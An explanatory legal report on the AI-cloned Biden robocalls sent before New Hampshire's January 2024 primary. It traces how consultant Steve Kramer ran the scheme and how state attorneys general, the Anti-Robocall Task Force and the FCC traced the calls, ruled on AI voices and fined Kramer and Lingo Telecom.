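# State attorneys general and the AI-cloned Biden robocalls: the Anti-Robocall Task Force, the FCC and what enforcement achieved

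## The calls of January 2024 and the people and laws involved

On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a phone call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the message, and an acquaintance of his had turned it into speech with publicly available voice-cloning software, which uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person. The message went out as a robocall, an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or computer-generated message. The calls also used spoofing, a much older form of forgery that makes a call display a number other than the caller's own. State attorneys general and federal regulators identified the companies behind the calls in about two weeks. The legal proceedings that followed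 tested how far laws written before voice cloning applied to deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of real people.

The fullest account of the calls is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of phone networks, fined Kramer. According to its transcript, the cloned voice began by complaining that Republicans were trying to get nonpartisan and Democratic voters to vote in the Republican primary. "What a bunch of malarkey," it went on, using a favourite word of Biden's. It told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", saying that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. This falsely implied that people had to choose between the two elections, when voting in a primary does not affect the right to vote in the general election. A final sentence, outside the cloned part,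 gave a number to call to be removed from the list.

Recipients saw that same number on their screens. The FCC withholds its owner's name, but Ramer and Swenson (2024), in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*, identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was also treasurer of a super PAC (a political committee that spends independently of any candidate) that was urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. At about 6:17 p.m., a stranger called her cellphone about a "political call" he had just received from her number, but she dismissed it. By eight o'clock, she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know. She called one back and reached a woman who said that President Biden had called her and asked to be taken off the list. On Monday morning, Sullivan reported the calls to the New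 Hampshire attorney general's office as attempted voter suppression.

The League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024), from a civil suit that the civic group and three voters brought against Kramer and the companies, describes how four people reacted to the cloned voice. Gail Huntley recognised Biden at once and at first supposed that someone had taken his words out of context. James Fieseher listened for 15 to 20 seconds, assumed that the campaign was calling, and hung up when he realised that the voice was urging him not to vote. Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich also thought it sounded like Biden but rejected the message. The voice convinced these listeners, but the content made them doubt the call. They were hardly typical, since Gingrich chaired her town's Democrats and Marashio was a long-time League member, who worried about people with less experience than hers.

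### A primary the national party had disowned

The advice to stay at home would have sounded stranger in a year when Biden was on the New Hampshire ballot. At his urging, the Democratic National Committee had rewritten its calendar so that South Carolina would vote first, on 3 February 2024, followed by New Hampshire and Nevada on 6 February, as PBS reported. New Hampshire law requires the state to hold its primary before any similar election elsewhere, so it voted on 23 January. Biden's campaign manager had already told the state party that Biden was "obligated to comply" with the national rules, according to WBUR (2023), and his name therefore did not appear on the ballot. Twenty-one other Democrats were on it, including Representative Dean Phillips of Minnesota, but the winner would receive no convention delegates (Loffman, 2024, *Biden isn’t on the ballot in New Hampshire’s primary. Here’s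 why*).

A committee of the national party went further in a letter of 5 January, reminding the state party of its instruction to "educate the public" that the contest was "meaningless". Three days later the state's attorney general, John Formella, ordered the committee to stop. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Unlawful Voter Suppression Cease-and-Desist Order* (2024) treated the word "meaningless" as an unlawful attempt to deter people from voting, under the same statute that Formella's office later used to charge Kramer. New Hampshire Democrats had therefore heard from their own party, a fortnight before the robocalls, that the primary did not count for much.

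The message's complaint about Republicans also had some basis in fact. Nearly 40 percent of the state's voters belong to neither party and may vote in either primary, and Loffman interviewed two longtime Democratic voters who planned to vote for Nikki Haley in the Republican primary. Biden's supporters had to teach people to skip the printed names and write his in at the bottom. A super PAC raised about $1.5 million for that effort, according to WUFT (2024), and Biden won the primary.

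### How Kramer put the call together

Kramer owned a small get-out-the-vote firm and claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. He had tried voice cloning before. The League's complaint alleges that in September 2023 he sent a robocall in an AI-generated version of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice to 300 likely Republican primary voters in South Carolina, asking whom they supported. He later claimed that it drew four times the response of a generic automated voice. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician skilled with AI tools, told reporters that Kramer had first hired him to make the Graham audio, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024).

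The FCC reconstructed the New Hampshire operation from subpoenaed emails, texts and call records and from a recorded interview with Kramer. It took one weekend:

- On Friday, 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that sends out recorded calls for clients, for a Sunday-night robocall of about 25,000 calls.
- At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed Carpenter a script he had written himself, with "malarkey" put in to catch the ear. At 10:13 Carpenter sent back two versions of the audio, which he had made with the text-to-speech software of the company ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid him $150 through the payment app Venmo.
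- The same day Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting a calling list. The file's title referred to Democratic presidential voters of February 2020, and Kramer described the people on it as registered Democrats who had voted before. He wanted dialling to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday and the recording to play to live listeners and answering machines alike. The audio followed half an hour later.
- On Sunday he told the company which number to display.

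Carpenter said the audio took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to produce, according to The Hill's *Dean Phillips campaign denounces ex-consultant’s alleged involvement in fake Biden robocall*.

Kramer chose the number more carefully. He told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and that he wanted the number of someone connected with the write-in campaign. He looked up the super PAC's filings with the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, and found Sullivan listed as treasurer with her phone number. Voice Broadcasting then proposed adding the closing sentence about removal from the list, and Kramer agreed. That sentence directed annoyed recipients to Sullivan, who had no call list.

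Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday. If dialling began on schedule, the company placed roughly 170 calls a minute and finished an hour and a half earlier than Kramer had allowed for. Kramer has spoken of sending the message to 5,000 people. The FCC took its higher figure from the company's records and does not explain the difference. The total may be higher still, because Lingo Telecom, one of the phone companies involved, told the FCC in May 2024 that it alone had carried 13,235 calls displaying the number. The disclosure came too late for the FCC to check, and the agency left it out of its calculations.

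### The companies between Kramer and the voters

Kramer, a consultant, had a recording and a list of numbers but could not put thousands of calls onto the phone network by himself. He used three companies, and different rules apply to each.

Voice Broadcasting dealt with the client, Kramer. According to the League's complaint, he had used the company since 2010 for hundreds of projects and millions of election calls. The complaint also alleges that the company's platform let customers choose the displayed number and that the company had no procedure for catching misuse. Life Corporation supplied the calling services and equipment, and passed the calls to phone companies that could connect them to the public network. The two companies share an address in Arlington, Texas, and the complaint alleges that both belong to a group of businesses that Walter Monk owns or controls.

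Lingo was one of these. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes it as the originating provider for 3,978 of the 9,581 calls, meaning the phone company that first put them onto the public network. Lingo also signed those calls under STIR/SHAKEN, the industry's system for certifying caller ID numbers, and gave them the highest grade without checking who owned Sullivan's number. The forfeiture order does not name an originating provider for the remaining 5,603. The FCC puts Lingo's headquarters in Southfield, Michigan, with operations in Dallas and in two towns in Alabama and Georgia, though early press coverage often called it a Texas company.

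Kramer has said that neither of the companies under investigation knew what he was doing. That is easy to believe of Lingo, which handled calls in bulk from another business. It is harder to believe of Voice Broadcasting, which had the recording on Saturday, added a sentence to the end, and emailed the file back to Kramer on Sunday afternoon, hours before the first call. This does not prove that an employee listened to the recording and recognised the president, but the company had ample opportunity to do so.

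### Kramer's explanation

For a month, nobody outside the operation knew who was behind the calls. Carpenter went to NBC News, which named Kramer on 23 February, and two days later Kramer issued a statement admitting that he had commissioned the calls. He said he wanted to show how easily one person could misuse AI and to force regulators to act. In an Associated Press interview, *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024), he described the scheme as a New Year's resolution prompted by frustration with slow regulation. He chose the Sunday before the primary because he expected even people with no interest in politics to be paying some attention. He estimated that he spent about $500 and got $5 million worth of media coverage.

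Kramer also had a client with an interest in the result, the Phillips campaign. NBC Los Angeles reported that it had paid him more than $250,000 around that time to gather the voter signatures needed to put Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. The campaign condemned the calls and said it would have fired him immediately if it had known. Kramer said in a radio interview that Phillips's people "had no idea" and that his contract covered only ballot access. In its order, the FCC attributed the scheme to Kramer alone.

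Kramer's conduct in the weeks before Carpenter spoke out counts against the public-spirited motive. On the Monday after the calls, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". Carpenter later declared in the League's lawsuit that Kramer had told him nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed, and he said publicly that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer told Ramer that he had always meant to stay quiet until after South Carolina's Republican primary on 24 February and then explain himself. That plan fits his silence far better than it fits a request to delete the emails, which would have been the best proof that the calls were a staged demonstration.

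His reason for picking Sullivan does favour him. He said he knew she had media contacts and "would blow it up", which suggests he did not want the calls to pass unnoticed. He may well have wanted publicity for the calls and anonymity for himself. The FCC did not need to settle the point, because he would have intended to deceive voters even if his aim was to provoke regulation.

Kramer also argued that he had suppressed no votes, since Biden won by a wide margin. But some of the people he called could have stayed home without changing the outcome, and the laws that mattered most to his case do not require the deception to succeed.

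### The authorities and the statutes

Both state attorneys general and the FCC could act. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies on behalf of residents and, in New Hampshire, prosecutes election crimes. Formella, the appointee of a Republican governor, was investigating a scheme aimed at Democratic voters. He worked alongside the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a bipartisan group of 51 attorneys general. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's chairwoman at the time, pointed out that AI-altered images had already appeared in the presidential campaign, but that New Hampshire "involved a phone call", which gave her agency a role. The FCC would have had little authority over the same recording posted on a website.

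The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, a caller needs the recipient's prior consent to play such a message to a cellphone, and generally to a home line as well. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, and a court may triple that if the caller acted knowingly. FCC rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, exempt political and other non-commercial callers, who may make up to three recorded calls to a home line in 30 days without consent if they honour requests to opt out. The exemption mattered in the League's suit because all three voters took the call on a landline. Kramer had a weak claim to it because the opt-out number he gave was a stranger's.

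Under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, spoofing the displayed number is illegal only when the caller knowingly transmits misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on what the call says or how the voice was made, so the FCC could apply the Act to Kramer without first deciding anything about AI.

The New Hampshire General Court's statute *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression* makes it a felony to knowingly attempt to deter someone from voting with "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". The crime carries three and a half to seven years in prison, according to Ramer and Swenson. This was the most severe penalty Kramer faced, and the statute was the only one of the three laws that would require a jury to consider what he had told voters about the primary.

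## Tracing the calls, the Task Force's letter and the FCC ruling on AI voices

Before anyone could use these laws, investigators had to find out who had sent the calls. Kramer had counted on the false number to hide him, but phone companies can trace a call without relying on the displayed number. Each company that carries a call records which company it came from, and a traceback follows those records backwards, starting with the number dialled and the time of a single call. The recipient's phone company looks up which company handed it the call, that company does the same, and so on until the trace reaches the originating provider, which knows its own customer.

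The Industry Traceback Group, a private group of phone companies formed in 2015, traces robocalls to their source. The FCC designated it the official body for tracebacks under a 2019 robocall law. According to the *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, two call-monitoring firms, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped identify the robocalls, and the state's Election Law Unit then asked the group to trace specific ones. The group traced many of the calls to Lingo and, one step further back, to Life Corporation and Walter Monk. It answered an FCC subpoena on 31 January, ten days after the calls.

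The traceback ended at Life because Kramer had never dealt with a phone company himself. On 6 February, Formella's office still could not say whether Life had been working for someone else. Life answered that question in its 7 February response to an FCC subpoena. The FCC cites that response as its source for the roles of Voice Broadcasting and Kramer, so investigators seem to have had Kramer's name about two weeks before NBC News published it.

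Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, analysed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software had produced it. Formella's office knew of press reports to that effect on 6 February but could not yet confirm them. The finding was correct, but it could not have led to Kramer without further evidence, since anyone could use the software. The traceback did not depend on AI and would have worked as well on a recording by a human impressionist.

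### The Task Force and its earlier warning to Lingo

The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force was about 17 months old when the calls went out. Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel announced in August 2022 that it had formed to pursue the telecommunications companies that bring most foreign robocalls into the United States. Indiana, North Carolina and Ohio lead it. The Task Force counts 51 members, including the District of Columbia, though some official releases, including New Hampshire's, give the number as 50.

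The Task Force has no legal powers of its own. Its lawyers rely on the powers of the member attorneys general, which it set out in a letter to Lingo (Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, 2023). Under the TCPA, attorneys general can ask a court to stop unlawful calls and to award money for each violation. Under the Truth in Caller ID Act, they can seek up to $10,000 per violation, or three times that for each day of a continuing violation. They can also enforce their own states' consumer protection laws and the Telemarketing Sales Rule, a federal rule against deceptive and abusive sales calls. Phone companies rarely write the messages they carry, but the rule also applies to a company that substantially assists a caller while knowing about the violations or "consciously" avoiding that knowledge.

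The Task Force's letter to Lingo is dated 3 November 2023, eleven weeks before the Biden calls. It was one of eight that the Task Force sent to internet phone companies after formally demanding information from them, according to State AG Report's *AG Task Force Issues Warning to VoIP Providers*. Lingo received its demand in August 2022. By the time of the letter, the Task Force had counted at least 517 traceback notices to the company since about January 2020, over suspected scams such as calls from fake government officials and fake warnings about Amazon charges.

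It also objected to how Lingo certified calls. The monitoring firm ZipDX had identified 439 suspicious calls that Lingo had signed and transmitted since August 2022. Lingo had given about 34 percent of them an A, the top STIR/SHAKEN grade, by which a provider vouches for the caller's identity and right to use the number. Lingo later gave the Biden calls the same grade. The attorneys general had therefore identified this weakness at Lingo before the primary and had responded with a warning.

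The attorneys general had still not sued Lingo in April 2025, when the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025) sent it a "second and final notice". The Task Force cited the Biden calls and more than 105 traceback notices since its first letter, and again threatened enforcement or a referral to the FCC. In the National Law Review article *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025), a defence lawyer wondered why the Task Force had not taken action if things were really so bad at Lingo.

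### The letters of 6 February 2024

Sixteen days after the calls, the Task Force and New Hampshire wrote to Life, and the FCC wrote to Lingo the same day.

The Task Force told Life, its owner and its executives to stop any unlawful call traffic immediately. It warned that they might otherwise be violating the TCPA, the Truth in Caller ID Act and state consumer protection laws, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Issues Bipartisan Warning* (2024). Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's publication, describes the evidence behind the letter. The Task Force had reviewed more than 20,000 calls that displayed Sullivan's number, more than double the count the FCC later took from company records. It thought some of them fitted the pattern of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a phone line with calls to put it out of use.

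The letter was a warning and carried no fine. If Life ignored it, an attorney general might sue, but the company already faced that risk. The Task Force threatened legal action only if Life continued to originate similar calls. The letter's legal basis was also uneven. The two federal robocall laws suited the facts, but New Hampshire's account of the letter adds the Telemarketing Sales Rule, and a message telling people not to vote is hard to classify as a sales call. The attorneys general also accused Life of the spoofing, for which the FCC eventually held Kramer responsible.

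New Hampshire's own order to Life relied on the state's voter suppression statute. Formella's office ordered the company to stop violating election law immediately and reserved the right to act on what it had already done. The order could have little immediate effect because the primary had taken place two weeks earlier. The subpoenas and document preservation notices the office sent to Life, Lingo and others the same day were more useful, because the investigation now depended on the companies' records.

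The FCC made the most immediate threat. It demanded that Lingo stop originating unlawful robocalls and published a notice to every other American phone company. As TLP's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* (2024) explains, the others could refuse Lingo's traffic in either of two situations:

- Lingo failed to deal effectively with its illegal traffic within 48 hours.
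- Lingo failed within 14 days to take effective measures to stop new and renewing customers from using its network for illegal calls.

A company that wanted to block Lingo needed only to notify the FCC and briefly explain why, and the FCC assured companies that they would not be liable for doing so. Blocking could have hurt Lingo badly without a court's involvement, since a phone company is of little use to customers if other networks refuse its calls. Lingo had already suspended Life's service when it learned of the investigation. It replied to the FCC on 7 and 20 February, meeting both deadlines. A letter alone did not guarantee better behaviour, since both Lingo and Life had received warnings about apparent robocall violations before, according to the FCC announcement carried by Telecompetitor.

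### What the FCC decided about AI voices

On 8 February the FCC announced a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which took effect at once. The TCPA restricts the use of an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define the phrase. The commissioners unanimously confirmed that it covers current AI technology that generates human voices. The ruling was narrower than the headline of the FCC's announcement (2024), "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal".

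The commissioners reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. If an AI system plays recorded speech instead, the voice is prerecorded, so the law applies either way. They also rejected the argument that software able to hold a conversation is equivalent to a live agent and therefore exempt. In 2020 the FCC had decided that the TCPA covers soundboard calls even though a human operator listens and chooses which recorded clips to play, and it now applied the same reasoning to AI. In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound that artificial intelligence originates.

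A caller using an AI voice therefore needs the recipient's prior express consent, which must be in writing if the call contains advertising or telemarketing. Emergency calls are excepted, and the FCC's existing exemptions, such as the one for political calls to home lines, still apply. The message must also begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. Kramer's message identified nobody, which would have been a problem even without an AI voice. The ruling does not prohibit voice cloning itself, so a candidate could still send a message in a clone of their own voice to supporters who had agreed to receive such calls. Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, describes the ruling as a clarification that does not expand the law's prohibitions.

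Work on the ruling also began before the New Hampshire calls. The FCC had opened an inquiry in November 2023, saying that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing law. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, Pennsylvania Attorney General Michelle Henry sent a letter on behalf of 26 attorneys general urging the FCC to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. Nobody who commented in the inquiry opposed that reading. Kramer said he had wanted to force regulators to act, but the calls can at most have sped up this ruling.

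State attorneys general could already sue over artificial voices under the TCPA. The "new tools" promised in the announcement amounted to an official answer to any defendant who argued that the law did not cover AI. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks, in his statement on the ruling, called the benefit "certainty of authority". Rosenworcel noted in hers that the FCC had memorandums of understanding with 48 state attorneys general to work together against robocalls. Such agreements create no new offences, but they make joint investigations easier. On 29 February, FCC and New Hampshire officials interviewed Kramer together.

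The FCC fined Kramer for spoofing and pursued Lingo for falsely certifying the calls, so neither later fine was based on the ruling. It mentioned the ruling in Kramer's case and said that a cloned voice combined with a false number may be further evidence of intent to defraud or cause harm. The TCPA would have covered the Biden message without the ruling, because Voice Broadcasting played a finished audio file, which made the voice prerecorded however it had been produced.

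### How well the ruling has held up

Starks's certainty lasted about 16 months, until the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a TCPA case about unwanted faxes, in June 2025. While the case was pending, the FCC had ruled that the TCPA did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court considered itself bound by that ruling because the federal Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts and allows only 60 days to bring them. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that a trial court in an enforcement case must interpret the TCPA for itself. It should give the FCC's reading appropriate respect but need not follow it.

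A defendant in a TCPA case, including one brought by a state attorney general, can now argue that the FCC was wrong about AI voices, but the argument would probably fail. "Artificial" in its ordinary sense describes synthetic speech well, and the appeals court in *Trim* used the word that way before the FCC ruled, though only in passing, in a case about text messages. Recorded messages like Kramer's are covered either way. The FCC's reading matters most for AI agents that compose their speech during the call. Even for those calls, a defendant would have to persuade a judge that a computer-generated voice is not artificial.

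The FCC's consent rules look more vulnerable. Earlier in 2025, a federal appeals court vacated a rule that required telemarketers to obtain consent for one seller at a time, as the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force acknowledged in its second letter to Lingo.

In August 2024 the FCC also proposed that callers disclose the use of AI at the start of a call and, when asking for consent, tell people that they might receive AI-generated calls. The Federal Register published the proposal the following month as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). RCR Wireless reported that Brendan Carr, the Republican commissioner who later became chairman, approved it along with the three Democrats, while the other Republican approved it in part.

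Consumer groups were still arguing over the details in November (National Consumer Law Center, *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, 2024), but the proposal appears to have gone no further. By October 2025 the FCC's priorities had shifted, and its three commissioners voted unanimously to consider simplifying or eliminating several TCPA rules. Hutnik and Wainwright (2025) report in *Look Who's Calling* that these included the requirement to give a phone number in prerecorded messages.

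The Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC for a waiver that would let political groups call cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices without prior consent. The FCC invited public comments on the request. Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that it could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices. Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the group argued the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, make polls more accurate and protect free speech. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, feared deceptive calls in the last days of the campaign, when there would be little time to correct them. On 7 October 2026 Swenson reported that a decision could come as soon as the end of that month.

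Under such a waiver, AI voices would still legally count as "artificial," but cellphone users would lose the main protection that this definition gives them against political calls. The laws against malicious spoofing and voter suppression would still apply to a repeat of Kramer's scheme.

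## The fines against the carrier and the consultant, and whether they can be collected

On 23 May 2024, four months after the calls, the FCC voted to propose fining Kramer $6 million for spoofing and Lingo $2 million for certifying the false number. The FCC proposes a civil fine, which it calls a forfeiture, in a notice of apparent liability. It gives the recipient a chance to answer in writing, then decides whether to impose the fine in a forfeiture order. Rosenworcel said the two actions would "tie up" the investigation. Neither action was against Voice Broadcasting or Life. Lingo settled within three months for half the proposed amount. Kramer never answered the notice and has refused to pay.

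### How phone companies vouch for a number

Under STIR/SHAKEN, the originating provider adds a signed statement to each call about how far other companies should trust the displayed number. A 2019 law and the FCC's rules required most phone companies to adopt it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. In its notice to Lingo, the FCC describes how it works:

1. The originating provider considers what it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.
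2. It adds the level and the caller ID information to the call's data and signs them cryptographically. To do this it needs a digital certificate, which shows other companies that the signer is a genuine provider with authority to sign.
3. The signed information travels with the call through any companies in between.
4. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and uses the attestation level, along with other information, to protect its customers, for example by blocking the call or flagging it as suspicious.

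An A means the provider put the call onto the network, can identify its customer and has "established a verified association" between the customer and the number. A provider gives a B when it knows the customer but has not verified the number. A C means the provider has no relationship with whoever started the call, which is common when calls arrive from abroad.

The signature shows which company vouched for the number, but not whether that company checked it. A false A-level attestation can therefore do more harm than a C, because it gives the recipient's phone company a reason to trust a forged number.

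### Why Lingo gave the calls an A

Lingo had assigned some phone numbers to Life. It had also sold Life SIP trunks, which are internet lines for large volumes of calls, and these allowed Life to display numbers from other phone companies. Sullivan's cellphone number, from US Cellular, was one of these. Lingo's policy was to give such calls an A if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers they used.

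Life had made that promise on a one-page, tick-the-box form that Lingo drafted. The form was dated 2 July 2021, two days after the STIR/SHAKEN deadline and two and a half years before Kramer chose Sullivan's number. Relying on this form, Lingo gave A-level attestation to all 3,978 calls that the FCC attributed to the company. B-level attestation would have been accurate, since Lingo knew Life but had not verified the number.

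Lingo's explanation changed during the investigation. On 20 February 2024 it told the FCC that the switch handling Life's calls had "inadvertently" signed them with an A. Five weeks later it said it had verified ownership of the number through its contract with Life. The FCC could not tell which account was true, but considered the attestation false in either case. The facts Lingo admitted when it settled match the later account and do not include a faulty switch. They also include earlier research on Life and its 16-year history as a customer as grounds for trusting the company.

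On 15 May, eight days before the vote, Lingo disclosed another 13,235 calls that had also received an A-level attestation. This was too late for the FCC to check them. At the rate the FCC applied to the other calls, the fine for these would have been $13.2 million.

The FCC was inconsistent about how much difference a proper check would have made. It wrote in one place that reasonable checks "could have potentially limited the consequences" of the scheme, and in another that they would probably have exposed the hoax and prevented what followed. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a call with a B-level attestation can still reach its recipient, and the FCC did not show that any company would have blocked these robocalls.

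### How the FCC arrived at $2 million and $6 million

The FCC multiplied an amount per call by the number of calls its staff had verified.

| | Lingo | Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | False A-level attestation | Spoofing with intent to defraud and cause harm |
| Calls in company records | 3,978 | 9,581 |
| Calls verified | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Fine per verified call | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Proposed fine | $2 million | $6 million |
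| Legal maximum per violation | $24,496 | $14,067 |
| Maximum for the verified calls | $49.0 million | $42.2 million |

The FCC had no standard fine for a false attestation, so it used the $1,000 per call it had applied in large spoofing cases. It kept that rate for Lingo but doubled it for Kramer because he had acted intentionally, caused substantial harm and committed what it called egregious misconduct. The agency added that his misuse of AI justified a larger penalty "as a matter of justice".

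The FCC said it counted only a sample because analysing every spoofed call can take a long time, and because in a large scheme a fine on some of the calls is enough to punish the offender and deter others. The time saved cannot have mattered much in Kramer's case, because staff only had to confirm that each call displayed Sullivan's number, and Life had already told the agency that all 9,581 did. A fine of $2,000 for every call would have totalled $19.2 million. Sampling effectively let the FCC choose a total it thought sufficient.

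That total was close to an earlier fine that Starks mentioned. In 2023, the FCC fined John Burkman and Jacob Wohl $5,134,000 over robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020, although that case rested on the TCPA.

### The findings against Kramer

The FCC found that Kramer had knowingly spoofed the number, intending both to defraud and to cause harm. Under the Truth in Caller ID Act, either intent would have been enough.

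The evidence that Kramer acted knowingly was strong. He had looked up Sullivan's number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to display it. Although the company placed the calls, the FCC's rule covers anyone who causes false information to appear "directly, or indirectly". The number was inaccurate because it was not Kramer's. It was also misleading because it suggested that the call came from New Hampshire and from someone in the Biden write-in campaign.

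For intent to defraud, the FCC borrowed the definition of fraud that courts have developed: a false statement about something important, which the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive. Courts normally also require that somebody relied on the statement, but the Act only requires the intent. The FCC therefore did not need to find a single voter who had stayed at home. It identified three false statements:

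- Biden had recorded the message.
- Voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November.
- Calling Sullivan's number would remove them from the list.

The claim about November is the most open to dispute, because the script never says outright that people may vote only once. The FCC inferred that from the advice to "save your vote". The other two statements are plainly false, and Kramer knew it, since he had commissioned the fake voice and knew that Sullivan had no list.

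The FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm both the voters he tried to keep from the polls and Sullivan, who had to deal with their calls. The intent to harm Sullivan is easier to prove because it does not depend on how anyone understood the message. The FCC had held in an earlier case that unwanted return calls are a harm under the Act. Kramer told investigators that automated calls always get a response and that he normally asked campaigns to supply a line that would not get tied up, but this time he gave Sullivan's cellphone number.

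Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the FCC's notice but offered no defence, and on 30 September 2024 the agency released an order imposing the full $6 million fine.

### The commissioners' dispute over Lingo

Carr voted for the proposed fine against Kramer but had doubts about the one against Lingo. Lingo had adopted STIR/SHAKEN, and the FCC accused it of choosing the wrong attestation level. Carr warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", by which he meant creating new duties while punishing a company for not meeting them. He agreed to the notice against Lingo because it was only a proposal, and said he would keep an open mind.

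Nathan Simington, the other Republican commissioner, went further, arguing that Lingo had "probably complied with industry standards", lax as they were. His reason was that the FCC had left the details to an industry group and had never demanded more than a customer's written assurance. Other phone companies now knew that Lingo's form was inadequate, but not what an adequate one would contain. He too agreed to the notice, but urged the FCC to write clear rules immediately.

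The majority answered that the existing standard already required more. To give a call an A-level attestation, the originating provider itself must have established the link between the customer and the number. One way the standard allows is evidence from a "business agreement" that the customer may use the number, and this gave Lingo its best argument. But the FCC found that Lingo could not use a general form to shift the whole duty to the customer. The industry body that oversees the certificates had also classified A-level attestations on illegally spoofed calls as improper.

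The majority had the better argument about Lingo's form, since a document from 2021 could not show that anyone had permission to use Sullivan's number in 2024. But Simington was right that the next company cannot tell from the standard how much checking is enough. Lingo settled the case before the commissioners had to give a final answer.

### What Lingo agreed to

The terms of the settlement, which the agency calls a consent decree, are set out in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), released on 21 August. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million in four instalments over a year and to follow new procedures:

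- It may give an A only to calls that display a number Lingo itself provided to the caller.
- Before selling SIP trunks to a business, it must obtain records confirming the company's legal name, address and good standing, and check that no court or agency has made a final ruling against it over robocalls.
- Before passing on calls from another phone company, it must obtain the same information and check that the company has an active filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's register of providers. The Industry Traceback Group must also confirm that the company has answered traceback requests on time for the past year.
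- It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for carrying calls.

Lingo must also train its staff, report any breach within 15 days and send the FCC regular compliance reports. These duties last three years, until August 2027, and the FCC can extend them by a year for each breach.

The limit on A-level attestations addresses what went wrong in January 2024. Sullivan's number came from another company, so Lingo could no longer give it an A, whatever Life promised. The customer checks would probably have made less difference, because Life was an established business that Lingo had known for 16 years, and the earlier warnings to Life were not final rulings. Lingo would have had to learn more about Life, but the decree does not require it to identify Life's customers, and Kramer was two companies removed from Lingo.

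The FCC had leverage over Lingo that it lacked over Kramer, because Lingo needs FCC authorisations to do business. In return for the settlement, the agency promised not to use the case to question Lingo's fitness to hold those authorisations unless new evidence emerged. Lingo also accepted that the $1 million was a debt to the government and gave up any right to a new trial if the FCC sued to enforce the agreement.

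### Collecting from Kramer

The FCC directed Kramer to pay within 30 days. In December 2025, after his acquittal on the state charges, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he was refusing to pay.

Simington had dissented from Kramer's fine. The order does not include his reasons, but he probably objected to the FCC's power to fine anyone. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury. That August, Simington vowed to oppose every fine until the FCC "formally determines the bounds of its enforcement authority", according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024). He made the vow in a case about children's television, and Radio World reported that he also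 dissented from fines over pirate radio. *Jarkesy* was especially relevant to Kramer because the FCC had applied the courts' definition of fraud to him without a jury.

The Supreme Court resolved that question in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* on 4 June 2026. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that the agency had denied them a jury. The Court ruled against them 8 to 1, but its reasoning helps those who have not paid. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FCC may issue these orders without a jury because they "did not create an obligation to pay".

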